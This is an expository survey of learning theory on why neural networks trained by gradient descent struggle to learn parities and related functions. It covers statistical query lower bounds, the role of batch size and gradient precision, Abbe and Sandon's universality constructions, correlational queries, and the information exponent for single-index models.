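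Networks can also use the signal in non-uniform inputs. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proves that if part of the data comes from a suitable non-uniform distribution, the first gradient step gives the hidden bits much larger weights than the others. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) reports experiments in which fully connected networks trained on strongly biased inputs quickly reached zero training loss and identified the hidden subset, but still made a substantial number of errors on uniformly random inputs. With 100 bits of which 90% are $+1$ on average, an input with equal numbers of $+1$ and $-1$ practically never occurs in training, so training doesn't correct the network's errors on such inputs.

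### One fixed parity

The query bound places no limit on learning a single fixed function, such as the parity of all $n$ bits, because a learner can have that function built in. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that a parity known in advance is not difficult, and noted that an LSTM, a network that reads the bits one by one and keeps a memory, can learn the full parity. Ordinary networks still have difficulty learning it, which two later papers attribute to the initial weights.

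*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) compared random signs with Gaussian values as initial weights. If the inputs and a hidden unit's weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, the unit's weighted sum of $n$ inputs is $n - 2D$, where $D$ is the number of positions in which the input differs from the weights. Each difference flips the sign of the parity, so the sum determines the label up to a sign that is the same for all inputs. A sum with Gaussian weights doesn't give $D$ in this way. For 101 bits, take the function that is 1 when a unit's weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with the full parity is 0.04 in absolute value for sign weights, and typically below 0.00001 for Gaussian weights.

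With sign weights, Abbe and colleagues proved that one exact gradient step on the output weights learns the full parity perfectly, using on the order of $n^4$ ReLU units. With Gaussian weights and the correlation loss, they proved that for every parity of at least half the bits, a polynomial-size network's accuracy is exponentially close to that of guessing after any polynomial number of steps. The second proof adds random Gaussian noise to each gradient, so it doesn't need adversarially chosen errors.

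They also trained a network with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 units on the full parity, using a batch size of 64, the hinge loss and seven runs per setting. At 50 bits the network learned from initial sign weights ($\pm1$), and its accuracy fell as they added more Gaussian noise to those weights. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.2, it still learned somewhat at 50 bits but not at 100, 150 or 200 bits. It also failed to learn at 50 bits when they set a third of the initial weights to zero or drew them from $\pm1$ and $\pm2$. For parities of 3 or 5 out of 50 bits, the choice of initial weights made no significant difference, because the hard part there is finding which bits are in the parity.

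Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that the failure with Gaussian weights extends to any fixed parity on $k$ relevant bits, for large enough $k$. Their result covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on the correlation loss by gradient descent with random Gaussian noise added at each step. Training needs a number of steps exponential in $k$ to make more than exponentially small progress, even though $k+1$ hidden units can represent the parity exactly. Their proof bounds the average squared correlation between a parity of $k$ bits and a random Gaussian half-space below $6e^{-k/4}$. Almost all of the gradient is therefore irrelevant to the target, and the weights move nearly as they would from the noise alone.

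The constants in this theorem are large, so with 1,000 hidden units, 100,000 steps and noise of standard deviation 1, it applies to the full parity only from about 2,000 bits. Abbe and colleagues saw failures at 50 bits. Their experiments also used a different loss, a deeper network and no added noise, so the difficulty probably extends well beyond the conditions of either proof. But they did only seven runs per setting, mostly on one architecture, which is too little to show how far.

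## Batch size and numerical precision decide whether the bounds apply (2018–2025)

The query bound for training runs assumes that an oracle supplies every gradient entry and may choose errors of up to $\tau$. In real training, the errors come from averaging the gradient over $b$ random examples and rounding the result. If $b$ is small and the rounding is fine, these errors do not hide the target, and some networks can learn functions that no efficient statistical query algorithm can.

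### A network that imitates any learning algorithm

In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon proved that single-example SGD can learn any class of functions that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from polynomially many examples. They constructed a polynomial-size network, with specific initial weights, that reaches almost the same accuracy as the algorithm after polynomially many SGD steps. The network's design does not depend on the target function. Gaussian elimination learns parities in polynomial time, so one of these networks learns them with SGD.

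The network carries out the learning algorithm while it trains. To do this, it needs one part that does the computation and stays fixed during training, and another that stores data.

The computing part relies on an activation function with flat ends. The function equals $x^3$ for inputs between −1 and 1, 2 for inputs above 1.5, and −2 for inputs below −1.5. The value 2 stands for "true" and −2 for "false". A unit that computes the "and" of two bits adds them and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. These values all lie on the flat ends, where a small change in a weight doesn't affect the output, so the gradient for these weights is zero and SGD never changes them. "Or" and "not" work in a similar way, and together such units can carry out any computation.

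The memory part stores each bit as the sign of a weight. A path of connections leads from this weight to the network's output, and the computing part can open or close this path. On a closed path the gradient is zero, so the bit doesn't change. On an open path, if the network's output is wrong, one SGD step multiplies every weight on the path by −1, which flips the bit. Abbe and Sandon choose the learning rate so that this factor is exactly −1.

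If the network's output is correct, the gradient of the squared loss is zero and the weights don't change. The network could therefore store only the examples it labels incorrectly, and these might not be typical. To avoid this, it picks a random label for each new example, prepares to store the input with that label, and outputs the opposite label. If the random label is correct, the output is wrong and the SGD step stores the example. Otherwise, the output is correct and the network skips the example. The network therefore stores a random half of the examples and needs about twice as many as the algorithm it simulates.

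To learn a parity on 100 bits, the memory needs room for 100 examples of 101 bits each, plus a small counter. For each new input, the network checks whether it is a sum (modulo 2) of inputs it has already stored. If so, the network outputs the sum of their labels, and if not, it tries to store the example. After about 200 examples, every input is a sum of stored ones, so all the network's answers are correct.

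The construction is far too large to build. Each memory path cubes a small number several times, so it contributes very little to the output, and at least $10^{79}$ paths must be open at every step to produce an output of 1 or −1. Abbe and Sandon note that an activation function with a smaller power, $11/9$ instead of 3, would reduce the number of paths to about a thousand. The conference version, *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), includes a network for parities with size and depth on the order of $n^2$ and $\log n$, respectively.

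A single network can even work for many learning problems. It imitates a procedure that trains every program of up to $\log\log n$ bits on the same examples and keeps the most accurate. For large enough $n$, this covers every problem solvable within a fixed polynomial limit on examples and time. But for a million input bits, $\log_2\log_2 n$ is about 4, so the procedure would only try programs of up to four bits.

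### Large batches with random noise

Abbe and Sandon also proved an opposite result for large batches. Here the learner trains any network by gradient descent, using $b$ fresh examples per step. At every step, it clips gradient entries to a fixed range and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. The noise is random rather than adversarial.

The result depends on the *cross-predictability* of the targets. Draw two target functions $F$ and $F'$ at random, with values ±1, and square their correlation. The cross-predictability is the average of this square:

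$$\mathrm{CP} = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[F(x)F'(x)]\big)^2\Big].$$

It is 1 if the target is always the same function and $2^{-n}$ for random parities, because two different parities have zero correlation.

The second quantity, $J$, measures how far the gradients would move the weights if the labels were coin tosses. It adds up, over all steps, the learning rate times the typical length of the gradient for one such example. Abbe and Sandon call it the *junk flow*. It does not depend on the target. After training, the probability of labeling a new input correctly, averaged over the targets, is at most

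$$\frac12 + \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1b + \mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The proof compares a run on the true labels with a run on coin-toss labels. In one step, the two runs move the weights by slightly different amounts, and the noise partly hides the difference. If two bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$ have centres a distance $\Delta$ apart, the probability of any event differs between them by at most $\Delta/2\sigma$. $\Delta$ is small on average over the targets if the cross-predictability is small. Adding up the differences in probability over all steps gives the bound.

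The $1/b$ term appears because two unrelated functions can agree by chance on a small batch. On a single example, any two functions either agree or disagree completely, so their squared correlation is 1. The bound then allows any accuracy, as it must, because single-example SGD is universal.

A *monomial of degree $k$* is a parity of $k$ of the $n$ bits, written as a product of ±1 values. A random monomial of degree $k$ has cross-predictability $1/\binom nk$. If $k$ is fixed, this shrinks only polynomially as $n$ grows, and gradient descent can succeed. One example is a network whose first layer computes all $\binom nk$ monomials. If $k$ grows with $n$, the cross-predictability falls faster than any inverse polynomial in $n$. Gradient descent on the population loss then fails if the network size, the number of steps, the learning rate, the gradient range and $1/\sigma$ are all at most polynomial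 in $n$.

The fourth root makes the bound weak for practical batch sizes. With a million examples per step, $(1/b)^{1/4}$ is about 0.03, so the bound guarantees accuracy below 51% only if $J$ is less than a third of $\sigma$. This requires the noise added to a single weight in one step to be larger than all the gradient steps put together.

For parities of any number of bits, Abbe and Sandon proved a sharper bound for the population gradient. Once $n$ is large enough, a polynomial-size network beats guessing by at most $2^{-n/10}$, even with nearly $2^{n/10}$ steps and a noise variance as small as $2^{-n/10}$. Noise this small is enough to hide the target in an averaged gradient, although a learner could remove it from labels by rounding and then use Gaussian elimination.

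Cross-predictability and the SQ dimension can lead to different conclusions about how hard a class is to learn. Suppose a class contains all $2^n$ parities and about $2^{n^2}$ functions that equal the first input bit on all but $n$ inputs. The parities make its SQ dimension at least $2^n$. But a function drawn at random from the class almost certainly equals the first bit on nearly all inputs, so the cross-predictability is close to 1 and a typical target is easy to learn.

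### Clipped and rounded gradients

For batch sizes between one example and very many, whether the bounds apply depends on how finely the computer rounds. Abbe, Kamath, Malach, Sandon and Srebro analyzed this dependence in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. In their model, the computer clips every entry of each example's gradient to the range from −1 to 1, averages over a batch of $b$ fresh examples, and rounds each entry to a multiple of the *gradient precision* $\rho$. An average within $\rho/4$ of a multiple must round to that multiple, and any other average may round up or down. With $\rho = 0.1$, an average of 0.32 becomes 0.3, while 0.34 may become 0.3 or 0.4. Learning counts as successful only if it works whichever way these averages are rounded.

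The clipping matters because the effect of a rounding error depends on its size relative to the gradient. Computers usually store gradients in floating point, which rounds small numbers more finely than large ones, so a fixed $\rho$ is a simplification.

In this model, SGD can do everything that statistical query algorithms can, whatever the batch size. For example, a gradient can answer the query of how often a yes-or-no property $\phi(x)$ equals 1 and the label is 0. The model $g_w(x) = 1 - w\,\phi(x)$ has a single weight, which starts at $w = 0$. It initially predicts 1 for every input, so only examples with label 0 contribute to the gradient of the squared loss, and each contributes $-\phi(x)$. After one step with learning rate 1, $w$ equals the fraction of the batch with $\phi(x) = 1$ and label 0. If one example in a batch of four meets both conditions, $w$ becomes 0.25.

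A larger model has a separate set of weights for each query, and its earlier weights determine the next query. If a batch is too small to estimate a query's answer within $\tau$, the model repeats the query on further batches and averages the answers. The required precision is $\rho = \tau/16$.

### Extracting one example from a batch

If the batch is small compared with $1/\rho$, SGD can also recover individual examples. The exact answer to a yes-or-no query on a batch of $b$ examples is a multiple of $1/b$, so rounding recovers it if the error is below $1/(2b)$. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues treat an example as a string of $n+1$ bits, the label followed by the input. Their procedure keeps a *prefix*, which is empty at first.

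1. Draw a fresh batch. Ask, all at once, what fraction of it begins with the prefix and, for each remaining position, what fraction begins with the prefix and has a 1 in that position. Turn the answers into exact counts.
2. If no example begins with the prefix, go back to step 1.
3. If exactly one does, the other counts are its bits. Output that example.
4. If several do, look at the bit after the prefix. Extend the prefix by a 1 with probability equal to the share of matching examples that have a 1 there, and otherwise by a 0. If the prefix is now $n+1$ bits long, output it. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

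Suppose the inputs have three bits and each batch has four examples, each written as a string with the label first. In the first batch two of the labels are 1, so the procedure tosses a fair coin, which gives the prefix 1. The second batch contains 0101, 1010, 0011 and 0100, and only one of these begins with 1. The fraction of the batch that begins with 1 and also has a 1 in the second position is 0. For the third position the fraction is 1/4, and for the fourth it is 0. Errors of up to 1/8 are allowed, so the answers might be 0.09, 0.17 and 0.05, but rounding to the nearest quarter still gives 0, 1/4 and 0. The example is therefore 1010, which means the input 010 with label 1.

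The output has the same distribution as a fresh random example, because each added bit is that of a randomly chosen example with the same prefix. On average the procedure uses on the order of $n$ batches for each example. Turning the queries into gradients uses up a factor of four in precision, which gives the condition

$$b\rho < \tfrac18.$$

Under this condition, SGD can collect enough examples to run any learning algorithm on them. The imitating network has polynomial size if the algorithm runs in polynomial time. For parities on 100 bits, the theorem guarantees that about 22 million steps are enough to collect the 110 examples for Gaussian elimination, with a failure probability of at most 1%. This is slow, but it takes far fewer steps than the number of queries a statistical query learner needs.

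The number of bits of precision required grows only logarithmically with the batch size. A batch of 128 requires $\rho$ below 1/1,024, and a batch of 1,024 requires $\rho$ below 1/8,192.

### When SGD is no better than an oracle

If the batch is very large, the batch average is so close to the population average that the rounding hides the difference, and a statistical query algorithm can imitate SGD. The algorithm queries each gradient entry with tolerance $\rho/8$ and rounds the answer to the nearest multiple of $\rho$. If the batch average is also within $\rho/8$ of the population average, it differs from the oracle's answer by at most $\rho/4$, so the rounding rule permits the rounded answer for the batch.

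This must hold for all $TN$ entries in the run. The condition is

$$b\rho^2 > C\log\frac{TN}{\delta},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the allowed loss in accuracy. If the network's size and the number of steps are polynomial in $n$, it is enough that $b$ grows faster than $\log(n)/\rho^2$. SGD can then learn only what $TN$ queries of tolerance $\rho/8$ can learn, and the query bounds apply.

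With $\rho = 2^{-8}$, the two thresholds are far apart:

| Examples per step | What mini-batch SGD can learn with a suitable network |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 32 | Anything that an algorithm can learn from examples |
| From 32 to well above 65,536 | At least what statistical query algorithms can learn; the upper limit is unknown |
| Far above 65,536 | Only what statistical query algorithms can learn |

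How far the batch size must exceed 65,536 depends on the run. For a million parameters, 100,000 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 257 million examples per step. The query bound for parities would then take effect at 59 bits. Even there, the bound assumes the worst permitted rounding, and a real computer's rounding might do less harm.

The middle range is hard to analyze because the batch average gives information about the sample as a whole, but usually not about individual examples. With 1,000 examples and $\rho = 2^{-8}$, one example can change a yes-or-no average by 0.001, about a quarter of a rounding step, so rounding usually removes its effect. But the average can differ from its population value by several rounding steps, so the rounded value still depends on which examples were drawn. A cleverly designed network might be able to use this dependence. Abbe,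 Kamath and colleagues left open whether one can, and no later paper seems to have settled the question.

### Full-batch descent

For full-batch gradient descent, the sample size $m$ takes the place of $b$. If $\rho < 1/(8m)$, a suitable network can extract all $m$ examples in on the order of $mn$ steps and run any learning algorithm on them. Full-batch descent needs finer rounding than mini-batch SGD because $\rho$ must be small relative to the whole data set, not just one batch. At $\rho = 2^{-8}$, it can extract fewer than 32 examples in total, while SGD with a small batch can collect any number over time. Extracting a million examples with full-batch descent requires $\rho$ of about $2^{-23}$.

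The opposite threshold is also much higher. Because every step reuses the same examples, the proof requires the sample to be accurate for every query that the run could ever make. The earlier answers consist of at most $TN\log_2(1/\rho)$ bits, so the number of possible queries is exponential in $TN\log(1/\rho)$, and the sample size needed is on the order of

$$m \approx \frac{TN\log(1/\rho)}{\rho^2}.$$

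For the same million-parameter run, this is more than $10^{16}$ examples. The paper also left open whether full-batch descent below that size can outperform statistical query algorithms, even with coarse rounding, if the network and the number of steps are large enough. Its theorems don't cover the most common practice, random mini-batches from a fixed data set, although its authors expect similar results there.

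### How much training reads from each example

Extraction also needs the answers to $n+1$ queries about the same batch. Yang's honest oracle returns exact averages, but it draws a fresh sample for every yes-or-no query, so it can't support extraction. A gradient step provides one answer for each parameter, all from the same batch.

Training that updates only a few weights per step loses this advantage. Abbe and Sandon considered single-example SGD with on the order of $\log n$ bits per weight. It needs at least about $2^{n/24}$ steps to learn parities if the number of weights it updates per step grows more slowly than $n/\log n$. If it updates on the order of $n$ weights per step, a suitable network can learn them in polynomial time.

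Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, proved a related bound for parities of $k$ out of $n$ bits. Their learner updates one weight per step, and the computer rounds each example's contribution to $r$ bits before averaging. Whatever the batch size, the learner needs a total number of fresh examples on the order of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\binom nk}}{2^r}.$$

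For 10 hidden bits out of 100, with $r = 8$, this is about 16,000 examples, ignoring the constant. With $r = 22$ it is less than one, so the bound rules nothing out at the precision of ordinary training.

The same paper states in its review of earlier work that "SQ lower bounds transfer directly to SGD". This is not true in general, because SGD that updates all the weights with fine precision can learn parities. The paper's theorem holds because it is restricted to one coarsely rounded number per example.

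### What training for every distribution implies

Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, used the equivalence for large batches to prove a limit on training that must work for every input distribution. Their theorem compares SGD with *random features*, a much simpler method that draws functions at random, without looking at the data, and learns only how to weight them in a sum. One example is a network that trains only its last layer and keeps the random initial weights in its hidden layers.

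Suppose mini-batch SGD, with a batch large enough for the equivalence to hold, can train some network to learn every function in a class under every input distribution. Then for most functions in the class, some weighted sum of random features also approximates the function well under every input distribution. "Most" can refer to any probability distribution over the class, provided it is fixed before the features are drawn. The number of features needed is at most polynomial in $TN/\rho^2$.

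The proof has three steps:

1. By the equivalence, a statistical query algorithm with $TN$ queries of tolerance $\rho/8$ can learn the class as well. The class therefore has an SQ dimension $s$ of at most about $TN/\rho^2$, up to a constant.
2. If $s$ is small, a random function from the class is a slightly useful predictor. Take a random function $g$ and one labeled example $(x, f(x))$. To predict $f(z)$ for a new input $z$, use $g(z)$ if $g$ was right about $x$, and the opposite of $g(z)$ if it was wrong. On average this beats a coin toss by at least a constant times $1/s^8$.
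3. *Boosting*, a standard method for combining many weak predictors into a strong one, turns these predictors into an accurate weighted sum.

The theorem shows that this kind of training can learn a class under every distribution only if random features can approximate most of its functions with polynomially many terms. This rules out parities, for which random features need exponentially many. The polynomial bound on the number of features is about $s^{24}$, which allows $10^{48}$ features for an SQ dimension of 100. The theorem therefore doesn't show that random features could replace trained networks in practice. It also doesn't show that SGD leaves its hidden layers unchanged, since it only guarantees that a good sum of random features exists.

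The theorem needs both conditions. With precision finer than $1/(8b)$, SGD can extract examples and learn parities under every distribution. Training for one suitable distribution can also succeed, as with parities on biased inputs. Karchmer and Malach see their result as a reason why assumptions about the data are so important in deep learning.

### Do artificial networks count?

All the networks that go beyond statistical queries have specially designed connections and initial weights. A NeurIPS reviewer of the universality result found the network's structure complex and doubted that it was relevant to networks used in practice. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues do not believe their own constructions resemble modern deep learning. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the network that learns parities "highly synthetic".

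Ordinary networks behave differently. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images of a 13-by-13 grid. Each square was black with probability 1/2, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network learned its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed only about 180 examples. One experiment with so little data doesn't prove that ordinary networks never learn such functions, but it is consistent with their other failures on long parities.

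The construction is also sensitive to noise. It still works if noise changes each weight by up to $1/(n^2T)$ per step, but larger random noise can make any network fail. Abbe and Sandon proved that single-example SGD fails on parities if the initial weights and every update include enough Gaussian noise and the derivatives of the loss stay bounded. If the learning rate shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion, the noise needed to cause this failure becomes much smaller than the gradient steps.

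Still, Abbe and Sandon's reply to the objection is sound as far as it goes. A theorem that no network trained by SGD can learn parities efficiently would be false, however strange the counterexample. Proving a limit on SGD therefore requires a condition that excludes the imitating networks, and a query bound alone does not supply one. For a batch of 128 and a precision finer than 1/1,024, the bound does not apply to SGD in general, so if such a run fails to learn parities, there must be another explanation.

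The objection is right that universality gives no reason to expect an ordinary network to extract examples through its gradients. The proofs show only that some network can. In an ordinary network, training would have to find the extraction procedure by itself, and nothing in the proofs suggests that it could.

One possible condition is a restriction on the initial weights. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Malach and co-authors that requiring the network's initial output to be close to zero can significantly change what gradient descent can learn. Abbe and Sandon consider standard networks with random Gaussian weights. They conjecture that a polynomial number of SGD steps will fail, even without added noise, if the average squared correlation between the target and such a network's initial output shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in $n$. Barzilai and Shamir instead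 prove limits for ordinary single-example SGD under conditions on the inputs and on how much the gradients vary in size.

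## The squared loss, correlational queries and reused data (2017–2026)

Batch size and rounding determine how much information a gradient carries about single examples. For real-valued labels, the loss function and the reuse of data also matter. With the squared loss and fresh examples, every gradient entry is a correlational query, which measures only the average of the label times a function of the input. Some targets are hard to learn with correlational queries but easy with other kinds of queries.

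### How the label enters the gradient

For the squared loss $\tfrac12(g_\theta(x)-y)^2$, the gradient for one example is $(g_\theta(x)-y)\,\nabla_\theta g_\theta(x)$. Averaging over the data gives

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[g_\theta(x)\nabla_\theta g_\theta(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[y\,\nabla_\theta g_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first term contains no label, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it. Each entry of the second term is a correlational query with $h(x) = \partial g_\theta(x)/\partial\theta_j$. This holds for every network, because $h$ may be any function of the input. $h$ changes from step to step, but if each step uses fresh examples, it never depends on the labels it multiplies.

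The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, is also linear in the label. The gradient of the absolute loss $|g_\theta(x)-y|$ is $\text{sign}(g_\theta(x)-y)\,\nabla_\theta g_\theta(x)$, which is not. The difference is unimportant if a label has only two possible values, because every function of such a label is linear in it.

### Networks that hide a sign pattern

Two papers from June 2020 used this to prove limits on learning networks with one hidden layer from Gaussian inputs. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, built target networks that behave like parities. They choose $r$ of the $d$ inputs and use $2^r$ hidden units, one for each pattern of signs on the chosen inputs. The output weight of a unit is the product of its signs. For $r=2$ and ReLU units, the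 four units add up to

$$\frac{|x_1+x_2| - |x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\;\text{sign}(x_1x_2)\,\min(|x_1|,|x_2|).$$

The sign of the output is the parity of the two input signs. For any $r$, reversing the sign of one chosen input reverses the sign of the output.

A Gaussian input is as likely as its mirror image, so two such networks for different sets of $r$ inputs are exactly uncorrelated, like two different parities. The counting argument for parities applies to them too. With 1,000 inputs and $r=10$, there are $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible targets, each with 1,024 hidden units. If the square of each target averages 1, one correlational query with a tolerance of 0.001 rules out fewer than a million of them, so a learner needs more than $10^{17}$ queries. In general, the number of queries needed grows like $d$ to a power proportional to the logarithm of the number of hidden units.

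Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, got an exponent proportional to the number of hidden units itself. Their target depends on a hidden plane. It has $2r$ ReLU units whose weight vectors point in evenly spaced directions around a circle in that plane, with output weights that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$. For $r=4$, in coordinates on the plane, the eight units compute

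$$f(x_1,x_2) = |x_1| + |x_2| - \frac{|x_1+x_2|}{\sqrt2} - \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2}.$$

Rotating the input by 45 degrees reverses the sign of $f$, so $f$ has zero correlation with every polynomial of degree less than 4. Two copies of $f$ on randomly chosen planes in $d$ dimensions therefore have a correlation of only about $d^{-2}$, or $d^{-r/2}$ in general. For the eight-unit network in 10,000 dimensions, this is $10^{-8}$. The learner then needs either a tolerance of about $10^{-4}$, which corresponds to a hundred million examples per query, or a number of queries exponential in a power of $d$.

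The alternating signs are essential. For a ReLU network with output weights $\alpha_i$ and hidden weight vectors $w_i$ of length 1, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the formula

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,(xx^\top - I)\big] = B\sum_i \alpha_i\,w_iw_i^\top,$$

where $B$ is a positive constant. If every $\alpha_i$ is positive, nothing cancels, and the matrix reveals the directions that matter. The same paper gives an algorithm for this case that runs in polynomial time for up to about $\sqrt{\log d}$ hidden units, and it needs only correlational queries. For the eight-unit network above, the sum is exactly zero.

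Goel and colleagues also trained networks on their own targets, which had 14 inputs and 128 hidden tanh units. A network with 640 hidden units fitted its 6,000 training examples almost perfectly, but its error on new examples stayed high. This result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it, because the theorem describes growth with $d$, and gradient descent on a fixed training set can do more than make correlational queries. Goel and colleagues exclude single-example SGD from their claims. A suitable network trained that way can simulate any polynomial-time learner, so an unconditional lower bound for it would prove that P ≠ NP.

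### Escaping the bound with a threshold

An algorithm can escape these bounds by applying a nonlinear function to the label before averaging. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2020), in *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, did this with *filtered PCA*. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which data vary most. Their filter keeps only examples with a large label, and estimates the matrix

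$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{|y|>s\}\,(xx^\top - I)\big]$$

for a threshold $s$. Directions on which the target doesn't depend contribute nothing to the matrix. In the directions that matter, the examples that pass the filter lie unusually far from the origin, because the output of a network with bounded slope can be large only if the relevant part of the input is.

In the eight-unit example, the output is at most 0.41 times the distance from the origin in the hidden plane, in absolute value, so a label beyond ±1 requires a distance above 2.4. About 0.7% of examples have such a label. Among them, the average squared coordinate is at least 3.9 in each direction of the plane, compared with 1 in every direction outside it. In 10,000 dimensions, a million examples are enough to distinguish the plane from sampling noise.

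In general one threshold guarantees only one relevant direction, and most of the proof deals with finding the others. The algorithm handles ReLU networks of any depth. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs a number of examples proportional to $d$ and time proportional to $d^2$, but both also grow exponentially with network size. Chen, Klivans and Meka described their networks as efficiently learnable functions that gradient descent will fail to learn. Their argument applies only to gradients that amount to correlational queries, because it relies on the correlational bounds.

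### Limits on all statistical queries

Exact real-valued labels make it hard to prove a bound against every kind of query. Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes observed in 2019 that a few queries are enough to learn the target if any two functions in the class differ on almost every input. A single exact label then almost always identifies the target, so the learner can number the functions and use one query for each binary digit of the target's number. Computing such a query may take an enormous amount of time, but the query model allows that unless it also limits computation.

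Goel and colleagues avoided the problem by switching to classification. Their labels are randomly +1 or −1, with probabilities that depend on the output of the hidden network. With only two possible labels and a known input distribution, correlational queries are as powerful as any others, so their bound holds for all statistical queries.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved the first such bound for ReLU networks with exact labels. They start from parity functions and turn each example with bits into one with Gaussian inputs:

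1. Each bit determines the sign of one Gaussian input, and the size of the input is random.
2. A ReLU network can't compute the sign of a number exactly, because it is continuous and the sign jumps at zero. The target network therefore includes a part that detects inputs too close to zero.
3. When this happens, the target's output is pushed down to 0. Otherwise it follows the parity of the signs.

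The detecting part does not depend on the hidden subset, so anyone can convert parity examples this way without knowing the subset. A query algorithm that learned the network would therefore also learn parities. Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi invented a version of this conversion in 2021 that added two hidden layers. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues needed to add only one, and computing a parity takes one more, so their target networks have two. Any two targets are both 0 on a substantial share of inputs, so the trick of identifying the target from one label fails.

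A learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial in $d$. This doesn't contradict filtered PCA, because these networks grow with $d$ and their hidden units have constants added to their inputs, which the filtered PCA theorem does not allow. The paper also shows that no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can learn such networks if learning with rounding, a problem from cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

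For one hidden layer with exact labels, the question remained open in 2022. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows, under a related cryptographic assumption, that when the labels contain a little Gaussian noise, no polynomial-time algorithm can do even slightly better than a trivial prediction.

### One hidden direction and the information exponent

The effect of the loss is easiest to measure when the target depends on a single hidden direction. In a *single-index model*, the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, $w^*$ is a hidden vector of length 1, and the label is a function of $z = \langle w^*,x\rangle$, possibly with noise. The learner knows the function and has to find $w^*$.

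The *Hermite polynomials* play the part that parities played for bits. The first four, scaled to an average square of 1, are

$$h_1 = z,\quad h_2 = \frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3 = \frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6},\quad h_4 = \frac{z^4-6z^2+3}{\sqrt{24}}.$$

Different Hermite polynomials of the same Gaussian variable are uncorrelated. For two directions $w$ and $w^*$ with *overlap* $u = \langle w,w^*\rangle$,

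$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_j(\langle w,x\rangle)\,h_j(\langle w^*,x\rangle)\big] = u^j.$$

A random starting direction has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ with $w^*$, so its correlation with the degree-$j$ part of the target is about $d^{-j/2}$, which is much smaller for higher degrees. The *information exponent* $k$ is the smallest $j \ge 1$ for which $\mathbb{E}[y\,h_j(z)]$ is not zero. For $y = z^3$ it is 1, because $\mathbb{E}[z^3\cdot z] = 3$. For $y = z^3-3z$ it is 3, because subtracting $3z$ removes this correlation.

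Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced the exponent and proved that it controls *one-pass* SGD, which uses each example once. Their version rescales the weight vector to length 1 after every step. It finds the hidden direction after about $d$ examples if $k=1$, about $d\log d$ if $k=2$, and about $d^{k-1}$ if $k\ge3$, apart from logarithmic factors. With far fewer examples, the overlap stays close to zero. When $k\ge2$, almost all the examples go into this early search. Once the overlap reaches any fixed size, the rest of training takes a number of examples proportional to $d$. Barzilai and Shamir have since proved a matching lower bound for SGD without the rescaling.

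### The third Hermite polynomial in 1,000 dimensions

Let the target be $y = h_3(z)$ with $d = 1{,}000$. Train a single neuron with activation $h_3$ and a small output weight, so that its output is negligible compared with the label. Up to a constant, one example moves the weight vector by

$$y\,h_3'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,x,$$

where $h_3' = \sqrt3\,h_2$ is the derivative. The average component of this vector along $w^*$ is $3u^2$. At the start $u$ is about 0.032, so the signal is 0.003. But the vector for one example has a typical length of $\sqrt{3d}$, or about 55, nearly all of it in irrelevant directions.

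Adding up $b$ examples multiplies the signal by $b$ and the noise by $\sqrt b$. The overlap of the total with $w^*$ is then about

$$\frac{0.003\,b}{55\sqrt b} = 0.000055\sqrt b.$$

This exceeds 0.032, the overlap of a random vector, only if $b$ is above roughly $d^2/3$, or 333,000. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, generalize this argument and get $d^{k-1}$. Progress then speeds up because the signal grows with the square of the overlap, so at an overlap of 0.5 the signal is 250 times as strong as at the start.

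Correlational queries can do better than this. Two targets with random directions have a correlation of about $d^{-k/2}$, so by the usual counting argument, any efficient algorithm that uses only correlational queries needs at least about $d^{k/2}$ examples, or about 32,000 here. Smoothing the loss makes it less bumpy around the starting point and lets gradient methods match this bound up to logarithmic factors.

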